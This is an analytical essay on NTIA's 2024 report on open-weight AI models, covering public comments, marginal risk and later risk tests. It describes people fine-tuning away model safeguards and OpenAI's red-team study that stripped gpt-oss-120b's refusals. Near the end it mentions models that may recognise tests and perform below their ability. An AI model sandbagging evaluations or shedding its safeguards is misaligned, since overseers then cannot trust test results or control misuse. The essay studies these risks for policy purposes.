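# The NTIA's 2024 Report on AI Models with Widely Available Weights

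## The executive order, its definitions and the public comments

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US Commerce Department agency that advises the President on telecommunications and information policy, sent President Biden a report on powerful AI models that anyone can download. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) found too little evidence either to justify restricting such models or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended letting developers release them for the time being, while the government monitored the risks and stayed ready to act.

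### What changes when a developer publishes weights

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output by doing calculations with a large set of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs the model on many examples and adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers, and customers can use the model only through a website or a programming interface (an API). Developers of open-weight models post the weights online, and anyone who downloads them has a copy of the model.

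Once a model's weights are public, other people can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new data, such as text in a language missing from the original training data. This takes far less money and skill than building a model from scratch. They can also use fine-tuning to remove safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests, and then share the altered model. Users also get around the safeguards of closed models with cleverly worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, but the developer of a closed model can screen prompts. NTIA judged that such defences do not work reliably once the weights are public.

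The developer also can no longer take the model back or see what people do with it. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, can delete a file but not the copies that users already have. Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no one party controls it. OpenAI (2024) told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to detect state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 and disrupt their work. It could not have done this if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines.

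Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model in private. Much of the appeal for a hospital or bank is that it need not send patient records or client data to the developer. Private use also means that nobody is watching when someone uses the model to prepare an attack. However, NTIA noted that people are more likely to run very large or heavily used models in commercial data centres, which affects whether a takedown request could work.

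### Section 4.6 and its definition

President Biden ordered the report in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which he signed on 30 October 2023 and President Trump has since revoked. Section 4.6 required the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public and report back within 270 days, by 26 July 2024. She had to act through the Assistant Secretary for Communications and Information, who heads NTIA, and to consult the Secretary of State.

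The Secretary had to consult companies, academics and civil society on the risks of people fine-tuning open-weight models or removing their safeguards, the benefits for innovation and research (including safety research), and the voluntary, regulatory and international ways to manage both the risks and the benefits. She then had to consult the heads of other agencies she thought appropriate and write a report to President Biden "based on input" from the consultation, with policy and regulatory recommendations. Section 4.6 asked for advice and did not restrict the release of any model.

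He was asking about one class of model only, the "dual-use foundation model". To fall in the class, a model must meet all of these conditions:

- it is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from the raw data, without human labels);
- it has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that make up its weights;
- it is applicable across a wide range of contexts;
- it performs at a high level, or could easily be modified to do so, on tasks that seriously threaten security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

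The order gives three examples of such danger. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. Or it might evade human control through deception. A model stays in the class even if it has safeguards, which makes sense given how easily people remove them.

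The size condition was already becoming a less reliable guide to capability while NTIA was writing its report. NTIA read "tens of billions" of parameters as at least ten billion, though the phrase would ordinarily suggest twenty billion or more. On 18 April 2024, Meta released Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model that fell below even the lower threshold, with eight billion parameters. On the model card, which appears in Microsoft's *Meta-Llama-3-8B*, Meta reported that the base version scored 66.6 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Llama 2 70B, from the previous generation and almost nine times as large, scored 69.7, while Llama 2 7B, the older model closest in size, scored 45.7.

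On other tests the small model seems to have beaten the larger one. A blog post, *Llama 3 8B Beats Llama 2 70B*, puts it ahead on four of six benchmarks, with 62.2% against 29.9% on HumanEval (programming) and 79.6% against 56.8% on GSM8K (school mathematics), and slightly behind on MMLU and WinoGrande. The blogger reports running the models personally but also credits Meta's documents, so the post may mix results from different test conditions. Even going by Meta's figures alone, a threshold of ten billion parameters would have covered the older model and missed a newer one of about the same ability.

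NTIA listed as a limitation of its report that it excluded many highly capable open-weight models because they had fewer than ten billion parameters. It also thought the number of parameters needed for advanced abilities might steadily fall. Biological design tools, which help design things like DNA sequences, were only just beginning to exceed ten billion parameters, but NTIA wanted them included in the discussion regardless of size because someone might use them to create biological or chemical weapons.

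NTIA wrote that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with weapons of mass destruction than the internet already did, and it was unsure how much open-weight models added to the danger of cyberattacks. It nonetheless called Mixtral 8x7B a dual-use foundation model. In practice, NTIA seems to have classified models by size and more or less presumed that they met the definition's condition about danger.

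### The request for comment

NTIA (2024) announced its consultation on 21 February, and the Federal Register (2024) carried the full request on 26 February. Comments closed on 27 March, thirty days later. There were nine numbered questions, most of them with several parts:

1. What should "open" and "widely available" mean? Would ten thousand recipients count, or a million? How long does it take before an open-weight model matches a given closed one?
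2. How do the risks of public weights compare with those of non-public weights, and with those of other software and information sources?
3. What are the benefits, for competition, research, safety, equity and national security?
4. Would publishing other components, such as training data, change the picture?
5. Which tests could show whether a release is safe, and can anyone regain control of weights that are already out?
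6. What are the legal and business issues, including licences and the lessons of open-source software?
7. What could government, industry or other countries do, and what part should hosting sites like Hugging Face play?
8. How can anyone make rules that will last? Is the computing power used in training a good trigger, as in the order's cutoff of 10^26 operations?
9. What else should NTIA consider?

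On 5 April, NTIA (2024) reported 332 written comments. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that promotes open-source software, gave a count of 362 in *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* and did not explain the difference. Susan Aaronson, a George Washington University professor who later studied the consultation, found 326 distinct comments after removing duplicates.

### What the commenters asked for

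A few commenters wanted the government to keep some weights private. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group, recommended better monitoring and forecasting of when highly capable AI might arrive, and a ban on the wide release of high-risk models' weights, in its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, explained the reasoning for such a ban in more detail.

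In *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), MIRI argued that a developer should release weights only when confident that this will not cause significant harm. It claimed that no method can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do, or rule out a capability afterwards. People keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model, through better prompts, added software or fine-tuning. A model that looks harmless at release may therefore turn out to be dangerous a year later, when nobody can withdraw it. MIRI wanted to set a precedent for later models, though it did not think those of 2024 could cause a catastrophe.

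On MIRI's own account of the science, it is hard to see how a developer of a powerful model could ever meet this standard. MIRI described a test for misuse in which an evaluator uses every known enhancement to try to get real help with, say, a biological weapon, and the model passes if the evaluator fails. But it added that undiscovered enhancements might invalidate the result. Taken strictly, then, the proposal comes close to a ban on releasing powerful models until the science improves. MIRI acknowledged a drawback, since outside researchers do important safety work on open weights, and it counted this work in favour of making current models more open. For later models, it suggested structured access, in which the government would help vetted researchers study the insides of a model without letting the weights spread.

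OpenAI wanted decisions about releasing both closed and open-weight models to be based on tests. Under its Preparedness Framework, it rated each of its models from Low to Critical in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and it would not deploy a model rated High unless safeguards reduced the risk to Medium. It proposed that any developer spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more on a model should assess it for catastrophic risk before release. It said cheaper models should be exempt because they were unlikely to be that dangerous and testing them might use up much of a small developer's budget. For open-weight releases, it wanted the tests to also cover how a malicious person could modify the model.

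This would weigh more heavily on open-weight developers, even though it is neutral on paper, because a company with a closed model can lower a High rating with monitoring and filters. OpenAI acknowledged that a company that publishes weights mostly cannot. OpenAI also sells closed models, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to the Open Source Initiative's summary of its comment, warned NTIA about AI companies that talk up the risks of open models to shield themselves from competition. That suspicion is fair, but it does not answer the technical point about safeguards. For a model too dangerous to release, OpenAI proposed preparing the world first, for example by giving operators of critical infrastructure early access or by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

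Far more commenters asked the government to protect or promote openness. Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) drafted the broadest statement, a letter of 25 March to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo titled *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). Twenty-three organisations and twenty-four academics signed it. They argued that open models let small firms build products cheaply and let regulators and journalists check AI systems for discrimination. They asked that policy rest on clear evidence of marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what closed models and older technology already pose. For disinformation, for instance, open models should be compared with what people can already do with a closed image generator or Photoshop.

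The letter's signers conceded that openness sometimes makes risks worse, but they still thought broad limits on weights would be harmful and probably impractical. They also thought such limits might be unconstitutional, because US courts had treated the source code of encryption software as protected speech. The analogy may not hold, since programmers write source code partly for other people to read, and nobody reads weights. The appeals court had also withdrawn one of the two rulings the letter cites, *Bernstein*, to rehear the case, as the signers acknowledged in a footnote.

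CDT's separate comment, *NTIA's Request for Comment regarding Dual-Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), focused on concentrated power. CDT argued that if a handful of closed systems dominate, a few companies will decide what knowledge and expression the technology allows, and a person wrongly rejected by one system may be rejected everywhere. Businesses that build on foundation models also told CDT in interviews that frequent changes to closed models made it hard to keep their own products stable.

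In *Comments of New America’s Open Technology Institute*, Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024) also worried about concentration, and judged that the benefits of open models outweigh the risks. They proposed a common set of rules for all foundation models, because models sit along a gradient of openness and regulators would struggle to place any one of them. The simplified chart they offered to show this difficulty also illustrates it unintentionally, because it lists Grok, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI, as having no published weights, while MIRI, writing on the same day, cited Grok-1 as a recent example of published weights.

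In its *Comments to NTIA on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, drew on the earlier fight over encryption, another technology with both civilian and hostile uses. It expected restrictions on open models to slow innovation, reduce competition and make the United States less competitive without reducing risk. It also wanted US officials to defend open models abroad.

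The two sides disagreed less about the facts in March 2024 than their recommendations suggest. MIRI thought existing models were probably not catastrophically dangerous, and the signers of the joint letter did not claim that openness was always safe. They disagreed about what to do when nobody can measure the danger well. MIRI would hold back a powerful model until its developer could be confident it was safe, while the signers would not restrict it until there was evidence of added harm. OpenAI's tests might in principle settle individual cases, but OpenAI called the science of such tests nascent.

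Commenters split the same way on computing power. MIRI accepted the order's 10^26 cutoff as adequate for the moment, at least for deciding which developers should share safety information, but warned that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching the performance of a model that just reached the cutoff in early 2024 would take only an eighth as much computation two years later, well under the cutoff. The signers of the joint letter doubted that computing power was a good measure of risk and asked for better proxies.

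### Two studies of the comments

NTIA did not publish a tally of how many commenters were on each side. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had submitted a comment himself, tried to produce one with AI. Ball's *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support* describes giving all 332 comments, more than half a million words, to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in a single prompt and to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in portions. Both models estimated that about 80% of the comments broadly favoured open models. Ball did not check the estimates by hand, and his own impression was closer to a 70–30 split. Almost all the organisations that wanted bans or severe restrictions were non-profits focused on AI safety. The supporters of openness ranged from the US Chamber of Commerce to the American Civil Liberties Union.

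The comments surely leaned in favour of open models, whatever the exact share. But according to Ball, many of the supporters thought that the most advanced models should start out closed and that open models of similar ability should follow after a delay. Ball also argued that openness should be the default and that its critics should bear the burden of proof. The count of comments is not enough to support that conclusion, because it includes only people who chose to write in.

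For *Talking to a Brick Wall*, Aaronson (2025) and her assistants listed every commenter and sorted them by how they described themselves.

| Type of respondent | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 241 | 74% |
| Firms | 30 | 9% |
| Think tanks and research groups | 25 | 8% |
| Non-profits and charities | 17 | 5% |
| Business or trade associations | 9 | 3% |
| Other | 4 | 1% |

About a third of the individuals (81) gave no name. Most of those who did had a direct stake in the matter, for example as engineers, artists or teachers, and very few wrote simply as consumers. Aaronson also cites a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people in which only 23% supported open-sourcing powerful AI models, while 47% opposed it and 30% did not know. The question presented arguments on both sides, and those against mentioned biological weapons, which may have influenced some answers. Even so, the large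 gap between 23% and Ball's 70 or 80% suggests that the docket is a poor guide to public opinion.

Aaronson mainly criticizes how NTIA handled the consultation. She rated it on a scale with five steps: informing the public, consulting it, involving it, collaborating with it and empowering it. She found that NTIA had stopped at the second step and had done little outreach beyond a few speeches. Most respondents answered only one or two of the 52 questions she counted. She wrote that NTIA did not respond to the comments or include any details of them in its report. When she asked for an interview, the agency scheduled one and then cancelled it.

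NTIA cited many individual comments in the report's endnotes and wrote in the main text that commenters generally agreed with judging open models by their marginal risk. It said it based its findings "in large part" on the comments and its meetings with experts. Nick Garcia of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had submitted comments, praised the report as informed by a diverse range of stakeholders through the comment process, though he was also pleased with the outcome.

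Citations show that officials read the comments, but it is harder to tell whether the comments changed anything. This is the part of Aaronson's criticism that holds up, because under the standard she applied, an agency should tell participants how their input affected the decision. Marginal risk is the most obvious place to look for influence because so many commenters pressed for it, but some of them were agreeing with NTIA at least as much as persuading it. In its February request for comment, NTIA had already asked how the risks of open models compare with those of closed models and of other software. Alan Davidson, then the head of NTIA, endorsed the idea of marginal risk in a speech on 21 March, four days before the joint letter, and Trivedi and Meysenburg commended the agency for it in their comment.

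## Marginal risk as the report defined and applied it

NTIA took its central idea, marginal risk, from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, who published *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) the day after the request for comment appeared in the Federal Register. They defined it as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or existing technology, such as web search. Some of them had recommended the idea before NTIA wrote its questions, in a policy brief of December 2023, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University.

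The paper's 25 authors were not neutral, since they included staff of Meta, Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI, all of which release or host open models, and of CDT, which helped draft the joint letter. But they concluded that open models did considerable harm in one of the two kinds of misuse they examined in detail.

### From six steps to three conditions

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from threat modelling, which security engineers use to work out who might attack a computer system and how. An analyst should:

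1. name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have;
2. describe the risk that exists without open models;
3. describe the existing defences;
4. present evidence of what open models add;
5. ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

A model that describes a dangerous germ adds little risk if Wikipedia has the same description, and an AI-written phishing email adds little if spam filters catch it. The paper checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. It judged those six insufficient to show that open models had increased the danger, but did not call them wrong. It also acknowledged that its method could not settle whether to release a model, because the method does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

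NTIA kept the two comparisons, with closed models and with older technology. It applied them to benefits as well as risks, and to effects that nobody intends, such as discrimination. It also added comparisons with smaller AI models and with weights that are already public. It did not take any risk through the six steps in order. Instead, it set three conditions that a risk or benefit must meet to count as marginal:

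1. It differs in size between dual-use foundation models with widely available weights and those without. An effect that both produce equally does not count.
2. It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for non-AI technologies and for AI models outside the definition, such as those with fewer than ten billion parameters.
3. It comes from models whose weights will become widely available in the future, over and above those whose weights already are.

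NTIA thought the third condition mattered most for policies that would restrict weights, since nobody can recall weights that are already out.

These conditions are stricter than the definition that precedes them. The definition compared open models with closed ones "or" with other technologies, much as Kapoor and colleagues had, but the conditions apply together. A risk must meet all of them, so its marginal size can be no larger than the smallest of the three gaps. If a new open model would help a poisoner far more than a search engine or a well-guarded closed model would, but only slightly more than a model already on Hugging Face, its marginal risk is slight by NTIA's test.

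Marginal risk can be slight even when total risk is very large. Total risk is all the harm expected from a threat, whatever tools people use. The same percentage increase means more harm when the total is larger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which appeared a month before NTIA's report, recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

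NTIA cautioned that its approach did not make it "wise to distribute an unsafe open model" merely because equally unsafe systems already existed, and said that governments should manage the risks of open and closed models alike. The caveat is sensible, but none of the three conditions puts it into effect. A second model exactly as dangerous as one already released would add no marginal risk under the third condition, however dangerous both were.

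NTIA also admitted that the test was hard to apply. Most research used models that were already public, which helps establish a baseline but cannot measure what a future release will add.

### Weapons and cyberattacks

NTIA saw two ways in which open weights might help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Open weights are available to people who could not build an advanced model or jailbreak a closed one, and altered copies can spread, along with instructions for misusing them, without the developer's knowledge. But NTIA found that no current model gave more help than the Internet already did, so the risk did not meet the second condition, regardless of how open and closed models compared.

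The evidence behind this finding was thinner than its wording suggests. On the same page, NTIA called it "unclear" how the information from open models compared with what people could get from closed models and search engines. The endnote to the finding cites no supporting study, only a counterpoint, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Kapoor and colleagues cited two supporting studies from early 2024, in which language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the Internet alone. NTIA cited one of them, by the think tank RAND, elsewhere in its discussion of weapons.

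NTIA also doubted that information was the main obstacle, because an attacker still has to produce the pathogen or chemical, which takes skill and laboratory equipment. It was more worried about biological design tools, which might create new information, whereas chatbots mostly repeat what is known. It thought the finding might not hold for later models, especially if developers trained them on confidential or specially selected data or improved their multi-step reasoning.

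On cyberattacks, NTIA described how attackers might use open models to write phishing emails, clone voices, produce malware, find software flaws or attack other AI systems. It cited a report that Llama 2 may have helped criminals steal employees' login details. But attackers' tools had been getting easier to obtain for years. Metasploit, a toolkit for testing and breaking into systems, was already free. Hackers also might not bother to rebuild their methods around a language model. NTIA called the marginal risk unclear and likely to vary with the type of attack and the attacker's existing skill. It suspected that open models would help most with phishing and similar tricks in the near term.

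Kapoor and colleagues had been more definite than NTIA about one cyber threat, the automated search for software flaws. They judged the marginal risk low because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. A closed model would not be much safer here, since its developer can watch what users do but cannot easily tell a criminal looking for flaws from a security engineer doing the same. They stated that their judgment assumes defenders will keep having better access to the best tools. They also complained that people often lump different cyber threats together, which NTIA did to some extent by calling the marginal risk from all of them "unclear".

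### Abuse imagery and the second condition

NTIA found a clear increase in risk from AI-generated sexual images of children and of real adults who had not consented. A company with a closed image generator can block requests for such images, but a user can fine-tune an open model to make them with only a set of photographs. Convincing fakes used to take considerable skill and time with photo-editing software. NTIA noted that the widely shared fake images of Taylor Swift in early 2024 came from a closed model, so closed models do not prevent the problem. It still concluded that open models had increased the risk beyond that posed by closed models and older technology, partly because people could now produce enough material to overwhelm moderators and the police.

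The models responsible were small. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator whose training data included known abuse images, has 860 million parameters. That is less than a tenth of the minimum for a dual-use foundation model, as NTIA interpreted the definition. The largest version of Stable Diffusion had about three billion parameters, and NTIA knew of no open text-to-image model with more than ten billion.

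Taken literally, the finding does not meet the second condition, which requires the risk to be greater for dual-use foundation models than for models outside the definition. The evidence of harm came from models outside it. To the extent that people were using image generators that were already public, the finding also fails the third condition. It does pass the looser test of Kapoor and colleagues, who compared open models only with closed ones and older technology and had no size criterion. They found a considerable marginal risk from intimate images made without consent. NTIA cited their paper in support and seems to have switched to their test without saying so.

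NTIA disclosed that its section on harms to society extrapolated from models below the size criterion, and it expected the threat to grow as open models advanced. That forecast may well be right, for example about realistic video, but NTIA presented the increase as something that had already happened.

The inconsistency probably did not change the recommendation. NTIA pointed out later in the report that restricting dual-use foundation models would not affect the small image generators, which is a good reason not to use that remedy for this harm. It is still odd that the test excluded the clearest damage from open weights in 2024 because the models were too small.

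Kapoor and colleagues thought it was generally too late to contain the models, since many run on an iPhone or a MacBook. They favoured acting against versions made specifically for abuse and against the images. Congress later targeted the images in the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Websites and apps that host users' content must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a procedure for requests.

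The Act places no limits on AI models or their weights. It covers publishing an image or threatening to publish one, but not making one in private. Kapoor and colleagues had doubted whether earlier proposals of this kind would work against images shared through anonymous or encrypted channels, and the same doubt applies to the Act.

### The same test for benefits

NTIA applied its definition about as loosely to benefits. One of its examples was Security-BERT, a system for detecting cyberattacks that researchers built by fine-tuning an open model. A firm can run it privately, which is an advantage over a closed model and satisfies the first condition. But Security-BERT is far too small to be a dual-use foundation model. NTIA conceded this in an endnote and argued that its abilities might indicate what larger models could do. If that argument justifies counting Security-BERT as a benefit, it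 also justifies counting abuse imagery as a risk, and the second condition then excludes neither.

### When the baseline moves

The third condition has a more serious problem, which would remain even if NTIA had applied it perfectly. In a hypothetical example, the risk from some threat stands at 20 units, and a government will block any release that adds more than 5. Five developers then release open models one after another, and each adds 2 units.

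| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Added since the last release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 22 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 22 | 24 | 2 | 4 |
| Third | 24 | 26 | 2 | 6 |
| Fourth | 26 | 28 | 2 | 8 |
| Fifth | 28 | 30 | 2 | 10 |

Every release passes because each one becomes part of the baseline for the next, but the total still rises by 10, twice the limit. If the government had measured from the starting point, it would have blocked the third release. The second condition does not prevent this increase, even though its comparison with non-AI technology stays more or less fixed, because a risk must also meet the third condition.

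Several critics have since published versions of this objection. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Measured against the second baseline, each model may look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. The paper also reviews AI developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they refer to. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes a similar argument and contrasts AI with older safety-critical industries, most of which use fixed criteria to judge the risk that remains after precautions.

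In *marginal risk is bs*, a post from his newsletter The Real AI, the AI researcher David Krueger argues that a developer can make any marginal risk as small as it likes by taking smaller steps. If ten companies each add 1% to the risk in a month, the total rises by 10%, though each company's contribution seems small. He compares this reasoning to a laboratory excusing its careless handling of viruses because another laboratory is just as careless.

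Developers do use moving baselines. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind's framework allows it to justify a deployment by its marginal risk relative to competitors. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models after concluding that they were not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests. The next developer could then have used all of these models as its baseline.

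*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, accepts marginal risk as generally sensible but questions whether matching a competitor leaves total risk unchanged. A company can't easily know how capable a rival's model is or how weak its safeguards are. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, also grow with the number of users, so a second poorly safeguarded model can do more damage even if it offers nothing new.

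Defenders of marginal risk can reply that a restriction only prevents what has not yet been released. By the fifth release in the example, 8 of the added units are already present and cannot be removed. Blocking the fifth model prevents 2 units of risk, not 10, so on this view officials should weigh those 2 units against the model's benefits. This was essentially NTIA's reason for the third condition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, has also raised a concern about fairness, since a fixed standard might hold back careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. The Forum acknowledges that a moving standard might allow "risk creep" and treats the choice as an open question.

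The reply is correct about any single decision. But a government usually makes a rule for a whole series of releases, and that rule can take account of their combined risk. In the example, judging each model separately would have prevented no risk. A rule that limited the total increase to 5 would have stopped the last three models and prevented 6 units of risk, provided that nobody released equivalents elsewhere.

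Small additions to risk can also mislead when any one of several models would be enough to cause the harm. A reader of Krueger's post gave an example with three developers, each 80% likely to build an AI capable of killing everyone and each with only a 10% chance of making it safe. The first to succeed determines what happens. The chance of catastrophe is 86.4% with two developers and 89.28% with three, so the third adds less than three percentage points to an enormous risk. Similarly, if five public models could each guide someone through making a nerve agent, withholding a sixth would barely reduce the risk. A government would have to act before the first such model was released, and measuring marginal risk can identify that release only if somebody does it in time.

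The concept remains in use despite the objection. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right way to evaluate greater openness. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing open models with existing tools and closed models, though it notes that most evaluations do not do so systematically. It also cautions that a comparison made at release cannot determine how much harm will follow, since people may later fine-tune the model and weaken its safeguards.

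A government could keep NTIA's third condition to estimate what blocking the next model could achieve, and also record how far total risk has risen since a fixed date. That record would show whether individually acceptable releases had become unacceptable together. Applying NTIA's caveat about unsafe models requires a measure like this, which its three conditions do not provide.

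## The argument against restricting open weights in 2024

NTIA compared three policies. The government could restrict the weights of some dual-use foundation models, for example by prohibiting publication, controlling exports, or requiring developers to widen access in stages. It could monitor the models and build the staff and expertise to respond to any danger. Or it could accept openness and leave safety to industry and researchers, and perhaps promote open models through subsidies and government purchasing.

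NTIA chose monitoring over restricting open weights or leaving everything to industry. It thought restrictions might keep specialised biological models away from attackers and slow rival militaries, but would also hold back research and might drive it abroad. Leaving everything to industry would burden developers least, but the government would struggle to understand the risks as they developed. NTIA admitted that monitoring would cost a lot of public money, and that compulsory disclosures could strain small companies and expose trade secrets.

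### The finding and how people read it

NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions "are currently appropriate" or that they "will never be appropriate in the future". The second point is easy to accept, since hardly anyone had claimed that no future model could be too dangerous to publish. People disagreed about whether publishing weights was safe enough in 2024, and NTIA wrote that models were changing too fast to tell whether the marginal risks of open models outweighed their marginal benefits.

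The publicity was more one-sided. In a press release of 30 July titled *NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation*, NTIA (2024) described its recommendations as "embracing openness", though it also mentioned monitoring. In the accompanying fact sheet, NTIA (2024) advised against restrictions for "currently available systems". This advice did not cover later systems.

Supporters of open models welcomed the report. Nick Garcia of Public Knowledge said NTIA had correctly concluded that many supposed justifications for restrictions "are not supported by concrete evidence", which is a fair account of half of the finding. Prem Trivedi stayed closer to the report's text in the Open Technology Institute's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance* (2024), saying that the marginal risks were still uncertain and that restrictions were not currently warranted.

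In a post dated 5 August 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that policymakers in Washington had been "debating a ban on open weight models" until the new administration changed course. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) quotes the post. President Biden's own Commerce Department had advised against restrictions just over a year earlier.

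NTIA gave its reasons in several different parts of the report. Put together, they amount to roughly the following argument, though the arrangement into four premises is a reconstruction and not NTIA's own:

1. The government should restrict weights only if the evidence shows that their marginal risks substantially outweigh their marginal benefits.
2. In July 2024, the evidence did not show this.
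3. Restrictions would damage research, transparency and competition, and would fail if other countries released similar models.
4. The government could still restrict later models if the evidence changed.

### Who should bear the burden of proof

NTIA did not say how much evidence a restriction would need. It wrote in one place that the risks must "sufficiently" outweigh the benefits and in another that they must do so "substantially". This vagueness matters less than which side has the burden of proof. When nobody knows whether the risks exceed the benefits, a model can be released if the rule requires proof of danger, but not if it requires proof of safety.

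NTIA defended its choice only briefly, citing a long US tradition of supporting wide access to digital technology and arguing that a ban would prevent the collection of evidence needed to judge open models.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for reversing the burden of proof because nobody can undo a release, and adds that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes releases as irreversible, and mentions the question of whether some open-weight models should have to meet special requirements.

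An example shows why irreversibility matters. Suppose that releasing a model would bring 100 units of benefit, 10 of them in the first year, but has a 5% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm. Releasing it immediately is worth 50 units on average (100 minus 5% of 1,000). Suppose also that a year of testing would reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous. Waiting loses the first 10 units of benefit but avoids the harm, so it is worth 85.5 units on average (95% of 90). Waiting is therefore better, even though an immediate release would do more good than harm on average.

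But the result depends on learning something during the year. If testers learn nothing, waiting is worth only 40 units (90 minus 50), and the delay is a mistake. If another developer publishes an equally dangerous model in the meantime, the harm happens anyway. NTIA's point about lost evidence is an objection of this kind, but it is only partly convincing, because government testers and selected researchers can study a model before its weights are public, although far more people can study it afterwards. People who doubt that tests can ever establish safety, as MIRI did, can't use the example to defend a short delay, because on their view the wait might never end.

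Reversing the burden for every model would also be excessive. *Beyond the Binary* notes that some of the ten most downloaded open text generators on Hugging Face are about 400 times larger than others, and argues against judging them all together. A narrower rule would require safety evidence only from developers of the most capable models. NTIA moved towards such a rule when it asked the government to define which models should be tested before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that such tests count an open model as dangerous at a lower measured level of capability than a closed one, because a well-funded attacker can make an open model more capable by fine-tuning it.

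NTIA was right to put the burden of proof on those who wanted to restrict the models of 2024. Even MIRI did not think these models could cause a catastrophe, so a ban would have had definite drawbacks and no clear benefit. This reasoning does not automatically apply to much more capable models.

### What later tests found

Later evidence can show how long NTIA's judgment stayed up to date, though not that NTIA misread the evidence it had in July 2024. The most detailed study of biological risk came from OpenAI, which tried to make its gpt-oss-120b model as dangerous as possible before releasing the weights in August 2025 (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

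They imagined an attacker who had technical skill and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its abilities. They then trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises. They compared these versions with three Chinese open-weight models and OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

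The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The extra training barely improved the hacking version, and neither it nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

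Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to what open models could do in biology. They probably overestimated this effect, because they did not give the Chinese models the same harmful training. They may have underestimated the absolute danger, because they used fairly small sets of training data and simple tools. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in a reassuring result. But the study was a much more realistic test than checking whether a model refuses dangerous requests, the test developers of open models had usually reported.

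The comparison with o3 is less reassuring because OpenAI was already treating a newer closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts the open model, gpt-oss-120b, only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical know-how and troubleshooting.

Models now score higher on tests, but it is still unclear how much they actually help with biological weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that they provide a great deal of relevant information and substantial help with design, but that help with carrying out the whole process remains low and uncertain. Some models may also recognise that they are being tested and perform below their ability. NTIA's doubt about whether information was the main obstacle therefore still seems reasonable.

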